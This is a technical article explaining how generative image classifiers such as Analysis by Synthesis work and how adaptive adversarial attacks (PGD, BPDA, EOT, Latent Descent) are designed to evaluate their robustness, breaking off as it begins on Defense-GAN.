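# Attacks designed for classifiers built from generative models

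## How generative classifiers decide and how they are attacked

A generative classifier labels an input by comparing how well a separate model of each class fits it. A classifier for handwritten digits has ten models, one for each digit, and returns the digit whose model gives the image the highest probability. Most neural networks that classify images instead map the pixels directly to a label. They are fast and accurate, but an attacker can change their answer from confidently right to confidently wrong by altering the image so slightly that people barely notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

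From about 2018, several research groups built generative classifiers to try to escape this weakness, and the standard attacks performed poorly against them. This could mean either that the classifiers were robust or that the attacks did not suit them. A generative classifier often has to search for a hidden code, integrate an equation or run a denoising process before it can classify an input, and this extra computation can make an attack fail without making the classifier more robust. To find out which explanation holds, researchers design adaptive attacks using knowledge of the particular defence. An adaptive attack that uses the classifier's own generative parts is a structure-aware attack.

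Generative models have not replaced adversarial training, an older defense that trains a network on adversarial examples. Models that compete on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on it, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). Some researchers use diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, for purification, which cleans an input before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Adaptive attacks have exposed weaknesses in that approach. Other researchers turn diffusion models into generative classifiers.

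### Bayes' rule

A discriminative classifier models p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the probability of the input under each class, and gets to the label through Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common class y is. Since p(x) is the same for every class, the classifier only has to find the y that maximizes p(x|y) p(y). In practice it adds the logarithms of the two terms and passes the resulting scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, point out that each score is the log-probability of that image and label occurring together. It is unclear whether the scores inside a discriminative network have a similar meaning.

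As a toy example, suppose a classifier has two equally common classes of 28-by-28-pixel image, dark and light, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The dark model is a Gaussian centred on 0 at every pixel, and the light model is a Gaussian centred on 1, both with variance 1. An image's log-likelihood under the dark model minus its log-likelihood under the light model is 392 minus the sum of all 784 pixel values. For a uniform grey image of brightness 0.3, the sum is 235.2, so the difference is 156.8 and the classifier gives the light class a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. Each pixel favours dark by a factor of only about 1.2, but the classifier is nearly certain because it multiplies that factor over 784 pixels.

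### Latent codes and the evidence lower bound

Naive Bayes, the best-known of the older generative classifiers, models images poorly because it treats pixels as independent of one another within a class. Deep generative models capture the dependence between pixels. Many of them use a latent code, a short vector z that represents how images of a class vary, such as in the slant of a handwritten 7. A generator G turns the code into an image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) combines a generator, called the decoder, with an encoder that takes an image x and returns a distribution q(z|x) over the codes likely to have produced it. The codes follow a simple prior p(z), normally a standard Gaussian.

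The probability of an image under such a model is an integral over every possible code, and for a deep network nobody can compute it exactly. VAEs put the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, in its place. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, start from this standard form:

log p(x) ≥ E_q( log p(x|z) ) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term measures how well codes drawn from the encoder reproduce the image, on average. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes, q(z|x), is from the prior. The bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by exactly the divergence between q(z|x) and the true distribution of codes for that image, so a poor encoder gives a loose bound. A classifier with one VAE per class compares ten bounds, and the gap between bound and true log-likelihood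 can differ for each. An attacker can therefore cause a misclassification by loosening the bound for the true class while barely changing the image's actual likelihood under that class.

### Four ways to compute the class score

Latent optimisation drops the encoder when the time comes to classify. For each class, the classifier tries out many codes and improves the best of them by gradient descent, looking for the z that maximises

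−‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − ‖z‖² / 2

where σ² is the variance of the pixel noise. Apart from a constant, this is the ELBO with one well-chosen code in place of the average. Schott and colleagues use it in Analysis by Synthesis, their classifier for handwritten digits, because an encoder is itself a neural network and open to the same small perturbations. The price is a whole optimisation loop, once per class, between the input and the label.

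Using a trained encoder takes much less computation. Li and colleagues run the encoder once per class, draw ten codes at random from its output, and decode them. They then average the ratio p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y) over the codes, a technique called importance sampling, and use the logarithm of the average as the class score. Except for the random draws, everything between input and label is an ordinary network pass.

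Some models give the likelihood exactly. PixelCNN, which Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used to model images, goes through the picture row by row and multiplies the probability of each pixel given all the earlier ones:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

Language models do the same with words. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, turned one into a text classifier by placing a class marker before the text, running the model once per class and choosing the class with the highest likelihood. Normalising flows compute exact likelihoods using a reversible transformation of the input. For all of these models, computing the label takes one pass per class and a sum of logarithms.

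Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, but they can't compute an image's likelihood in a single pass. Li, Kumar and Pathak therefore score each class by its denoising error. The classifier mixes the image x with random noise n to form √a · x + √(1 − a) · n, where a controls the amount of noise. Given this noisy image and a class, the network predicts n. The score is the negative squared error of this prediction, averaged over many draws of n and a, so the class with the lowest average error wins. This average score approximates an ELBO with reweighted terms. Scoring each class takes many network passes on noisy copies of the input, and some diffusion classifiers also adjust the input before they compute the error.

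### The off-manifold conjecture

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Researchers idealise that part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels. Proponents of generative classifiers hope that adversarial examples lie off this surface, an idea Li and colleagues call the "off-manifold" conjecture. If it holds, generative classifiers should resist many attacks, because their scores depend on how close an input is to each class's manifold.

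Decent evidence supports the conjecture. Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked a separate discriminative network with several methods. The adversarial images had systematically lower likelihoods than clean ones, although the PixelCNN was trained without information about the network or the attacks. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the distance from the manifold directly, using synthetic letters whose manifold was known by construction. Projecting adversarial images back onto the manifold nearly always recovered the original image, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to it. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations also push the internal representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, off the manifold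 of clean data.

But in the PixelCNN experiment, random noise also lowered the likelihood without reducing accuracy as much, so low likelihood does not by itself cause errors. It does not prevent them either, because a classifier that must return a label only compares likelihoods. An image can be very improbable under all ten classes but slightly less improbable under the wrong one.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gave a more direct reason for doubt. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a gradient search that could move only along the sphere found errors. The nearest error they found was 0.18 from a typical point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest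 two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They also proved that for any model that misclassifies a small fixed fraction of the sphere, the average distance to an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows.

Stutz and colleagues also found errors on approximate manifolds of real images by perturbing an image's latent code and decoding the result. These on-manifold examples were harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples, and they looked like meaningful edits, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail.

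Both experiments attacked discriminative networks. They are strong evidence against purification, which returns the input to the manifold and then has an ordinary classifier label it. They are weaker evidence against generative classifiers. Li and colleagues argue that if the model of p(x, y) is accurate, an input close to the "dog" manifold either shows a dog or is ambiguous. This argument depends heavily on the model's accuracy, and a learned density is only an approximation.

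### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not their values. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may be class probabilities or just the label.

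An attacker's capability usually means a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed in a stated norm. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. In the toy classifier, the grey image turns "light" once the pixel sum passes 392. The smallest change that achieves this in both the L∞ and L2 norms is to raise every pixel by just over 0.2, which gives an L2 norm of just over 5.6. The smallest change in the L0 norm is to turn 225 pixels white. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right when the attacker may use the whole budget.

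The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

x ← Proj( x + α · sign( ∇L(x, y) ) )

where L is the classifier's loss on the true label y, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Proj clips the result back inside the L∞ budget. For other norms the step takes a different shape. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary feed-forward networks, though, and it does not carry over to a classifier with a search loop inside.

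An attacker who has no usable gradient can estimate one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) does this with SPSA, a finite-difference method. SPSA draws a vector v of random +1s and −1s, evaluates the loss at x + δv and x − δv for a small δ, divides the difference by 2δ and multiplies by v. The attack averages the results over many draws of v, uses that average in place of the gradient, and otherwise proceeds as in PGD.

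Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, keeping a random step only if the label stays wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that its perturbations are often about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but that it needs many more queries. Both kinds of gradient-free attack have difficulty with randomised classifiers.

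### Why a failed attack proves little

If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 2, the smallest harmful perturbation for that image is at most 2. If the attack fails, the smallest harmful perturbation could be any size. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, and measured robust accuracy is at least as high as the true value. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true and measured risk a model's "obscurity to an adversary", and it can be very large. PixelDefend, a purifier built on PixelCNN, scored 75% on CIFAR-10 under its original style of evaluation and less than 10% under the SPSA attack.

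A defence can fail even after its designers have tested it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way. Establishing a lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. Such proofs exist for some models, but they cover only the inputs that have been checked, and the radius they guarantee is often far smaller than the smallest perturbation that attacks find.

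### Gradient masking, BPDA and EOT

The usual culprit behind a misleading failure is gradient masking: the model hides or distorts its gradients while the adversarial examples stay where they were. The grey image shows how. Let the attacker change each pixel by up to ε = 0.25. Raising all of them from 0.3 to 0.55 brings the sum to 431.2 and flips the label to light, so a successful perturbation exists inside the budget. (Whether a person would now agree with "light" is beside the point.)

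If PGD uses the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p(dark|x), the gradient at every pixel equals the probability of light, about 10⁻⁶⁸. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Random restarts do not help, because random changes to 784 pixels nearly cancel. They shift the sum by about 4, and it would have to rise by more than 50 before the gradient was large enough to store. An experimenter would record the image as robust at 0.25, when the true limit is 0.2. If the attacker instead maximises log p(x|light) − log p(x|dark), with no softmax, the gradient is exactly 1 at every pixel and the attack succeeds in five steps of 0.05.

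Defensive distillation failed in much this way. It trains a network with the inputs to its softmax divided by a "temperature" such as 30, which makes those inputs grow in proportion. The division is removed at test time, so the softmax saturates. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported gradients smaller by factors of up to 10³⁰ and took this for reduced sensitivity. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that in many cases the gradient had become too small for a 32-bit variable. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner made three minor changes to a standard attack, including shrinking the softmax inputs again, and got the network to give their chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images of handwritten digits.

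Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways a defence's design can spoil gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients change with every random draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. All three problems can occur in generative classifiers.

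| Scoring method | Between input and class score | Likely trouble for gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Latent optimisation | Choice of a starting code, then a descent loop | Jumps between starting codes; vanishing or exploding gradients through the loop |
| Trained encoder | Encoder, random codes, decoder, log of an average | Randomness; score terms of very different size |
| Exact likelihood | One pass, sum of logarithms | Large score gaps that saturate the softmax |
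| Averaged denoising error | Many passes on noisy copies | Randomness; heavy computation |

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack defences with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass, but computes the gradient as if the part that shatters it, g, were a smooth function that behaves similarly. If g only cleans the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can use the identity function, and the gradient of f(g(x)) becomes the gradient of f evaluated at the cleaned image. Because this gradient is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well works far worse or not at all.

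Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so for a classifier f with random draws r₁, …, rₙ the attacker uses

∇E( f(x) ) ≈ (1/n) · ( ∇f(x; r₁) + … + ∇f(x; rₙ) )

and feeds the result to PGD.

An attacker can avoid differentiating through a defence's long loop by changing variables. If the defence projects its input onto a generator's manifold, the attacker can search over codes z and submit G(z), which a perfect projection would leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, a purifier. Latent optimisation allows a different shortcut. Once the search has found the best code z for a class, a small change in the image x affects the score, to first order, only through the reconstruction error. The gradient of the score is then (G(z) − x)/σ², which points from the image towards its reconstruction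 for that class, so the attacker does not need to differentiate through the loop.

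## Analysis by Synthesis and the Latent Descent attack

In 2018 Schott and colleagues argued that MNIST, the standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, was not a solved problem, although most researchers thought it was. The best defence of the time, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, resisted the L∞ changes used in its training, but small L2 and L0 changes still fooled it. It also assigned digits with high confidence to images that looked like noise. Schott and colleagues instead proposed Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a generative classifier with one VAE per digit.

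They also designed an attack called Latent Descent specifically for ABS, and ran it alongside a range of general-purpose attacks. Latent Descent was not the strongest, at least partly for reasons that can be seen in the model's equations.

### How ABS classifies an image

Each of the ten VAEs trains only on images of its own digit and uses latent codes of eight numbers. To classify an image x, ABS runs a separate search for each digit. It tries 8,000 random codes, keeps the one with the best score, and improves it with 50 steps of Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, to get a code z*. The class score s(x) is the latent-optimisation objective at z*, which is the sum of the reconstruction term −‖G(z*) − x‖² / 2σ² and the prior term −‖z*‖² / 2. ABS predicts the digit with the highest score.

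The random codes are meant to keep the search out of poor local optima. They cover the space thinly, since even a regular grid of 8,000 points in eight dimensions has only about three points along each axis. ABS therefore depends on the Adam steps to refine the search, and it takes 500 of them to label one image.

ABS turns scores into probabilities by multiplying each score by a constant, exponentiating it, adding a small offset η, and dividing by the total over all classes. An ordinary softmax has no offset and depends only on differences between scores, so it can assign near-certainty to one class even when every class explains the image very poorly. With the offset, the probabilities for such an image all approach one tenth. The offset never changes which digit is most probable, but it flattens the probabilities far from the data, so an attacker there would do better to work with the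 scores.

The search avoids an encoder that small perturbations could fool. It can also keep the class scores from changing abruptly, which an encoder doesn't guarantee. Without the prior term, a class score depends only on the distance from x to the nearest image that the class's generator can produce. If x moves by some amount, its distance to a fixed set of images can't change by more than that amount. The scores therefore change only gradually as x is perturbed, at least if the search always finds the best code.

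Binary ABS uses the same trained weights but first sets every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white already, and both versions label 99.0% of clean test images correctly. Thresholding erases any change that doesn't move a pixel across 0.5. Binary ABS also multiplies each class score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06, which Schott and colleagues fitted to improve accuracy.

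### The attack, step by step

Latent Descent uses the reconstructions that ABS computes anyway:

1. Run the latent search on the current image for every class, and find the wrong class with the highest score.
2. Decode that class's best code to get its reconstruction of the image.
3. Move the image 1% of the way towards the reconstruction.
4. Repeat from the beginning until ABS returns a wrong label.
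5. Run a ten-step binary search inside the last 1% move to find more precisely where the label changes.
6. Run another binary search along the straight line between this adversarial image and the original, to make the perturbation as small as possible.

The attack recomputes the most likely wrong class at each step, so the target can change. It doesn't require the gradient of the classifier with respect to the image. Pixel values also don't need clipping, because every intermediate image is a blend of two images whose pixels already lie between 0 and 1.

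The attack should also nearly always end in a misclassification, because the wrong class's reconstruction error falls towards zero as the image approaches that class's reconstruction. How far the image has to move is not certain and depends on the direction.

### The best direction, from the envelope theorem

The definition of the ABS score implies a better direction than the one Latent Descent takes. The derivation below does not appear in the paper by Schott and colleagues.

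An attacker wants to raise the margin, which is the score of the wrong class minus the score of the true class:

m(x) = s_wrong(x) − s_true(x)

The label changes when the margin passes zero. For a small step of fixed L2 length, the margin rises fastest along its gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of each class score.

A change in x affects a class score in two ways. It changes the reconstruction error directly, and it also moves the best code z*. By the chain rule,

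∇s(x) = (G(z*) − x) / σ² + (∂z*/∂x)ᵀ · ∂s/∂z

where the last factor is the slope of the score with respect to the code, taken at z*. At an exact optimum that slope is zero, because otherwise a slightly different code would score higher. The whole second term disappears, however strongly z* depends on x. Economists know this result as the envelope theorem. What remains is the shortcut from the end of the previous section.

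Subtracting the two gradients gives

∇m(x) = ( G_wrong(z*) − G_true(z*) ) / σ²

where each generator uses its own best code. The image x has cancelled out. The best L2 direction runs from the true class's reconstruction to the wrong class's reconstruction.

Latent Descent instead moves along G_wrong(z*) − x, which is the sum of two parts:

G_wrong(z*) − x = ( G_wrong(z*) − G_true(z*) ) + ( G_true(z*) − x )

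The first part is the margin gradient, up to scale. The second pulls the image towards the true class's reconstruction, which makes the image a cleaner example of the digit it already shows. If the image contains a smudge that neither generator can draw, part of the Latent Descent perturbation goes towards removing the smudge.

A small example illustrates the drawback. It uses an image with three pixels, x = (1, 0.2, 1.5), and ignores the usual limits on brightness. The true class can generate any image of the form (z, 0, 0), and the wrong class any image of the form (z, 2, 0). The example also omits the prior term, so the classifier picks the class with the closer reconstruction.

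Both searches return z = 1. The reconstructions are (1, 0, 0) for the true class and (1, 2, 0) for the wrong one, at squared distances of 2.29 and 5.49 from x. They differ only in the second pixel, and the label changes when that pixel of x passes 1. The shortest successful perturbation therefore raises it from 0.2 to 1, a change of length 0.80. The margin gradient is proportional to (0, 2, 0), so it points in the same direction as this perturbation.

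Latent Descent moves toward (1, 2, 0), in the direction (0, 1.8, −1.5). It must cover 44% of the distance to raise the second pixel to 1, which takes 59 steps, each covering 1% of the remaining distance. This also lowers the third pixel from 1.5 to about 0.83, although that pixel has no influence on the label. The perturbation has length 1.04, which is 30% more than necessary. The final binary search can't correct this because it moves back along the same line.

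The waste depends on the angle between the two directions. If ABS reproduces the image almost perfectly under the true class, G_true(z*) − x is close to zero and Latent Descent is nearly optimal. The less of the image the true class's generator reproduces, the further the attack's direction is from optimal.

ABS stops after 50 steps, so its codes are only approximately optimal, and the term that the derivation treats as zero is only small. Where two distant codes explain an image about equally well, a tiny change to the image can change which one fits better, and the gradient then jumps. The margin gradient is also the best direction only locally, so on a curved decision boundary an attacker has to recompute it as the image changes.

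Schott and colleagues wrote that the structure of ABS "prevents the computation of gradients", and they acknowledged that this might give the model an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically instead, by changing one pixel at a time and classifying the result. With 784 pixels, one estimate takes at least 785 classifications, or about 390,000 Adam steps. The envelope formula would have taken much less computation, because it needs only the reconstructions from a single classification.

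### Results under L2 attacks

Schott and colleagues recorded the size of the smallest successful perturbation each attack found for each test image. They reported the median of these distances and the accuracy remaining at a fixed budget (1.5 for L2). An image the model already misclassified counted as distance zero, and a failed attack counted as infinite distance. The table gives both figures for the attacks most relevant here.

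| L2 attack | ABS | Binary ABS | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Descent | 2.7 / 85% | 2.6 / 97% | not applicable |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 2.4 / 83% | 1.4 / 41% | 5.1 / 90% |
| Iterative gradient attack, estimated gradients | 3.1 / 87% | 1.6 / 63% | 3.4 / 88% |
| Boundary Attack | 2.6 / 83% | 6.0 / 91% | 1.4 / 37% |
| Transfer from another network | 4.6 / 94% | 2.5 / 86% | 3.7 / 94% |
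| Best of all L2 attacks | 2.3 / 80% | 1.3 / 39% | 1.4 / 35% |

ABS did well by comparison. An ordinary convolutional network had a median of 1.1 and an accuracy of 8% under all the attacks together, and a nearest-neighbour classifier had 1.5 and 53%. Schott and colleagues also found that the adversarial images for ABS tended to look like something between the original digit and the new one, whereas those for the ordinary network were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

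On ABS, Latent Descent was slightly worse than DeepFool and the Boundary Attack, even though DeepFool used estimated gradients and the Boundary Attack used only predicted labels. DeepFool's method fits the derivation above because it treats the margin as linear and jumps to the point where the margin would reach zero. In the three-pixel example, with exact gradients, DeepFool would find the shortest perturbation in one step. An estimate of the margin's gradient is noisy, but it leaves out the pull towards the true class's reconstruction.

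Step sizes and the choice of loss matter as well as the direction, since the iterative gradient attack also used estimated gradients but did worse than Latent Descent. Taking the best attack's result for each image lowered the median to 2.3, below that of any single attack, so different attacks worked best on different images.

The gap is much more serious for Binary ABS. At a budget of 1.5, all the attacks together reduced its accuracy to 39%, while Latent Descent alone left it at 97% and made it look like the more robust version of the model. Its median of 1.3 under all the attacks is about the same as the adversarially trained network's and slightly below the nearest-neighbour classifier's.

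Thresholding probably explains most of this. Suppose a pixel is black in the original and white in the wrong class's reconstruction. Latent Descent brightens it a little at each step, but this has no effect on Binary ABS until the pixel reaches 0.5, after about 69 steps. All other such pixels cross the threshold at about the same time. The attack can't flip only a few influential pixels, and its binary searches only move along straight lines.

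The two reconstructions contain enough information to choose. With the codes held fixed, and ignoring the small class-specific factors, turning pixel i from black to white changes the difference between the two squared errors by

2 · ( G_wrong(z*)ᵢ − G_true(z*)ᵢ )

in favour of the wrong class. An attacker could rank the pixels by this gain, relative to the cost of moving each to the threshold, and flip the best ones first. This also follows from the definitions, and Schott and colleagues did not test it.

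The adversarially trained network shows the same problem with a different attack. Its median distance was 5.1 under DeepFool with estimated gradients but 1.4 under the Boundary Attack. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median above 5. An evaluation that relies on one attack, tailored or not, can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Results under L∞ and L0 attacks

ABS without thresholding is weak against L∞ perturbations. The attacks found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.23, and at the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 they reduced its accuracy to 8%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network.

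This is unsurprising given the Gaussian noise model. ABS sums squared errors over all the pixels, so small changes to many pixels can add up to a large error. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.23 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 6.4, nearly three times the median L2 distance at which ABS fails. The margin gradient leads to the same conclusion. To first order, the best L∞ attack moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of G_wrong(z*) − G_true(z*), so every pixel on which the two reconstructions differ contributes.

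Binary ABS did far better, with a median distance of 0.44 and an accuracy of 77% at a budget of 0.3. Its median distance beat the adversarially trained network's 0.34, but its accuracy at 0.3 was lower. Schott and colleagues point out that the adversarially trained network was optimised for exactly that budget, and that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

Most of the improvement over an undefended network comes from thresholding, a preprocessing step that suits nearly black-and-white images. An ordinary convolutional network with the same thresholding reached 0.34 and 64%, up from 0.08 and 0% without it. A pure black or white pixel must change by about 0.5 to cross the threshold, so an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip only the grey pixels. The generative model adds some further robustness.

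Both ABS and Binary ABS were clearly more robust to L0 attacks than the alternatives. The median attack had to change 22 pixels for ABS and 36 for Binary ABS, compared with nine for the ordinary network and four for the adversarially trained one. Most of this evidence comes from the Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The attack adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one by one as long as the label stays wrong.

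The L0 and L2 results for Binary ABS are slightly hard to reconcile. If every pixel were pure black or white, flipping one would mean changing it by 0.5, and an L2 distance of 1.3 would allow about seven flips, far fewer than the L0 result of 36. The L2 attacks may have fitted more flips into that distance by choosing grey pixels at the edges of strokes, some of which lie close to the threshold. Or the Pointwise Attack, which starts from random specks, may have missed much smaller sets of pixels, in which case the L0 robustness of Binary ABS is lower than reported.

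### The estimated lower bound

Because its scores change gradually, ABS also allows an estimate of how far away the nearest adversarial example must at least be.

Let r be the distance from the image to its reconstruction under the true class, and let d be the distance to the nearest image that a given wrong class can generate. Leave out the prior term for now. After a perturbation of L2 length ε, the true class's old reconstruction is at most r + ε away. Every image that the wrong class can generate is still at least d − ε away. The wrong class can't win as long as r + ε is smaller than d − ε, so the label is safe from that class if

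ε < (d − r) / 2

The smallest such value over the nine wrong classes is the bound for the image.

With the prior term, the argument gives the wrong class the benefit of the doubt and assumes that its best code has no prior penalty at all. The bound then becomes

ε < (d − r) / 2 − σ²‖z*‖² / ( 2(d + r) )

where z* is the true class's code for the original image. If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero. The closed formula that Schott and colleagues print is slightly different: it has d where their own two inequalities lead to d², and it lacks a factor of 2σ². This looks like a typesetting slip. If it is one, their reported numbers are unaffected.

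In the three-pixel example, r is 1.51 and d is 2.34, so the bound is 0.41, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.80. The bound is loose because it assumes that a single perturbation can move the image directly away from the true class and directly towards the wrong one. Those directions are very different here, since raising the third pixel would take the image away from both classes.

Schott and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example, which averaged 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS over the MNIST test set. For comparison, they cite a guarantee of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko obtained in 2017 for a network with 99% accuracy. For L∞, the median estimate for ABS was 0.06. The L2 estimate for ABS is less than a third of the median distance that the attacks reached, although a mean and a median aren't strictly comparable. The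 true robustness of ABS could lie anywhere between the estimated bound and the distance the attacks reached.

The bound is an estimate because the calculation assumes that the latent search finds the global optimum. If the search misses the best code for a wrong class, d comes out too large and the bound overstates the model's robustness. A miss for the true class is harmless, because it makes r larger and the bound smaller. Schott and colleagues consider their estimates very tight, since the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions and they add brute-force sampling. They report an error of 0.005 across runs with different random seeds, but this measures how much the runs differed and would not reveal an optimum that every run missed.

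The bound also assumes an ideal ABS that always finds the best code, whereas the one people would actually run stops after 8,000 guesses and 50 steps. A perturbation might lead its search for the true class to a poor local optimum, and the label could then change within the supposedly safe distance. Schott and colleagues' attacks did not target this weakness directly.

### Later tests

Schott and colleagues released their trained model so that others could attack it. In *Analysis by Synthesis*, Rauber later published a complete reimplementation and the raw data behind the accuracy curves, though he could not guarantee that the new code was equivalent to the original. *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) attacked an ABS model that distinguished 3s from 5s. Its adversarial examples had an average L2 distance of 4.85, compared with 6.16 for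 its version of Latent Descent. Its pixel scale is twice as wide as that of Schott and colleagues, which doubles the L2 distances.

A different kind of test drops the perturbation budget and checks whether the images ABS classifies as digits also look like digits to people. Schott and colleagues began this kind of testing by changing images of random noise until a model assigned at least 90% confidence to a chosen digit. The ordinary network and the adversarially trained one both reached that level on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not classify such images with confidence.

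Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial Stimuli*, compared nine MNIST models more systematically. For a pair of models, they started from noise and optimised an image until one model detected, say, a 7 but no 3, while the other detected a 3 but no 7. At least one model must be wrong, and people can judge which. Researchers therefore don't have to assume, as they do with ordinary adversarial examples, that the perturbation hasn't changed the correct label.

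When both models were discriminative, the images usually looked meaningless to people. When one was ABS and the other discriminative, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, matching the one ABS reported. Golan and colleagues then showed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit was to be present. Across the whole set, ABS's ratings correlated best with the participants' ratings. A much simpler generative model, which compares an image with every training example of each class, came second.

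Golan and colleagues also tested whether ABS did better because it has a separate network for each digit. They trained ten small discriminative networks in the same arrangement, but this did not improve agreement with people. ABS kept its advantage when they started the optimisation from real digits instead of noise.

These results support the idea that ABS has learned something about the shape of digits, although it predicted people's ratings significantly worse than the other participants' ratings did, and it did worse than the discriminative models on the ordinary MNIST digits. The results are weaker evidence about its worst-case robustness, because the optimiser that produced the images may have missed meaningless images that ABS would accept.

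That optimiser again used numerical gradients, because Golan and colleagues considered an analytical gradient impossible for a model that searches its latent space. They began with pixel changes as large as the whole brightness range and gradually reduced them to 1/256 of it. For the models that did have analytical gradients, this coarse method got stuck in poor solutions less often than standard gradient ascent. An attack built on the envelope formula might therefore also benefit from large exploratory steps, even though the formula gives the exact local direction.

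Two related studies question whether a large distance to the nearest label change is always desirable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered MNIST digits within L0 and L∞ limits to try to change the digit that people see, and had 40 people label the results. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) developed the test further. Both studies included ABS and Binary ABS. People did report a new digit for some of the images, so a classifier that kept the old label was wrong, even though the usual measure of robust accuracy would count its answer as correct. This matters for limits as large as those where Binary ABS looks strongest.

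ABS has been difficult to extend beyond digits. It needs a separate VAE and search for every class, and a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. A Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, identifies one cause, which it calls "out-of-domain reconstructions". A powerful generator can produce images unlike those it was trained on, and if the generator for one class can reproduce images of another, its reconstruction error no longer separates the two. The thesis presents a method that reduces this problem and, with other changes, extends robust generative classification from simple digits to structured colour images. It also finds that the measure of similarity between an image and its reconstruction becomes critical for CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of ImageNet, and proposes one that improves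 the results significantly.

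## Defense-GAN and attacks through the latent search

Analysis by Synthesis searches for latent codes and uses the result as its class score. Defense-GAN runs almost the same search but uses it to clean the image, which an ordinary network then classifies. This difference makes a useful gradient much harder to compute. In 2018 the Defense-GAN paper reported accuracies above 90% on MNIST under white-box attacks. By mid-2019, other researchers' attacks had lowered this accuracy to 55% and then to 3%.

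### How Defense-GAN labels an image

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) starts with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains a generator G against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, until G turns random codes into images that resemble the training data. Unlike ABS, which has one VAE per digit, Defense-GAN uses a single generator for all classes and trains it without labels.

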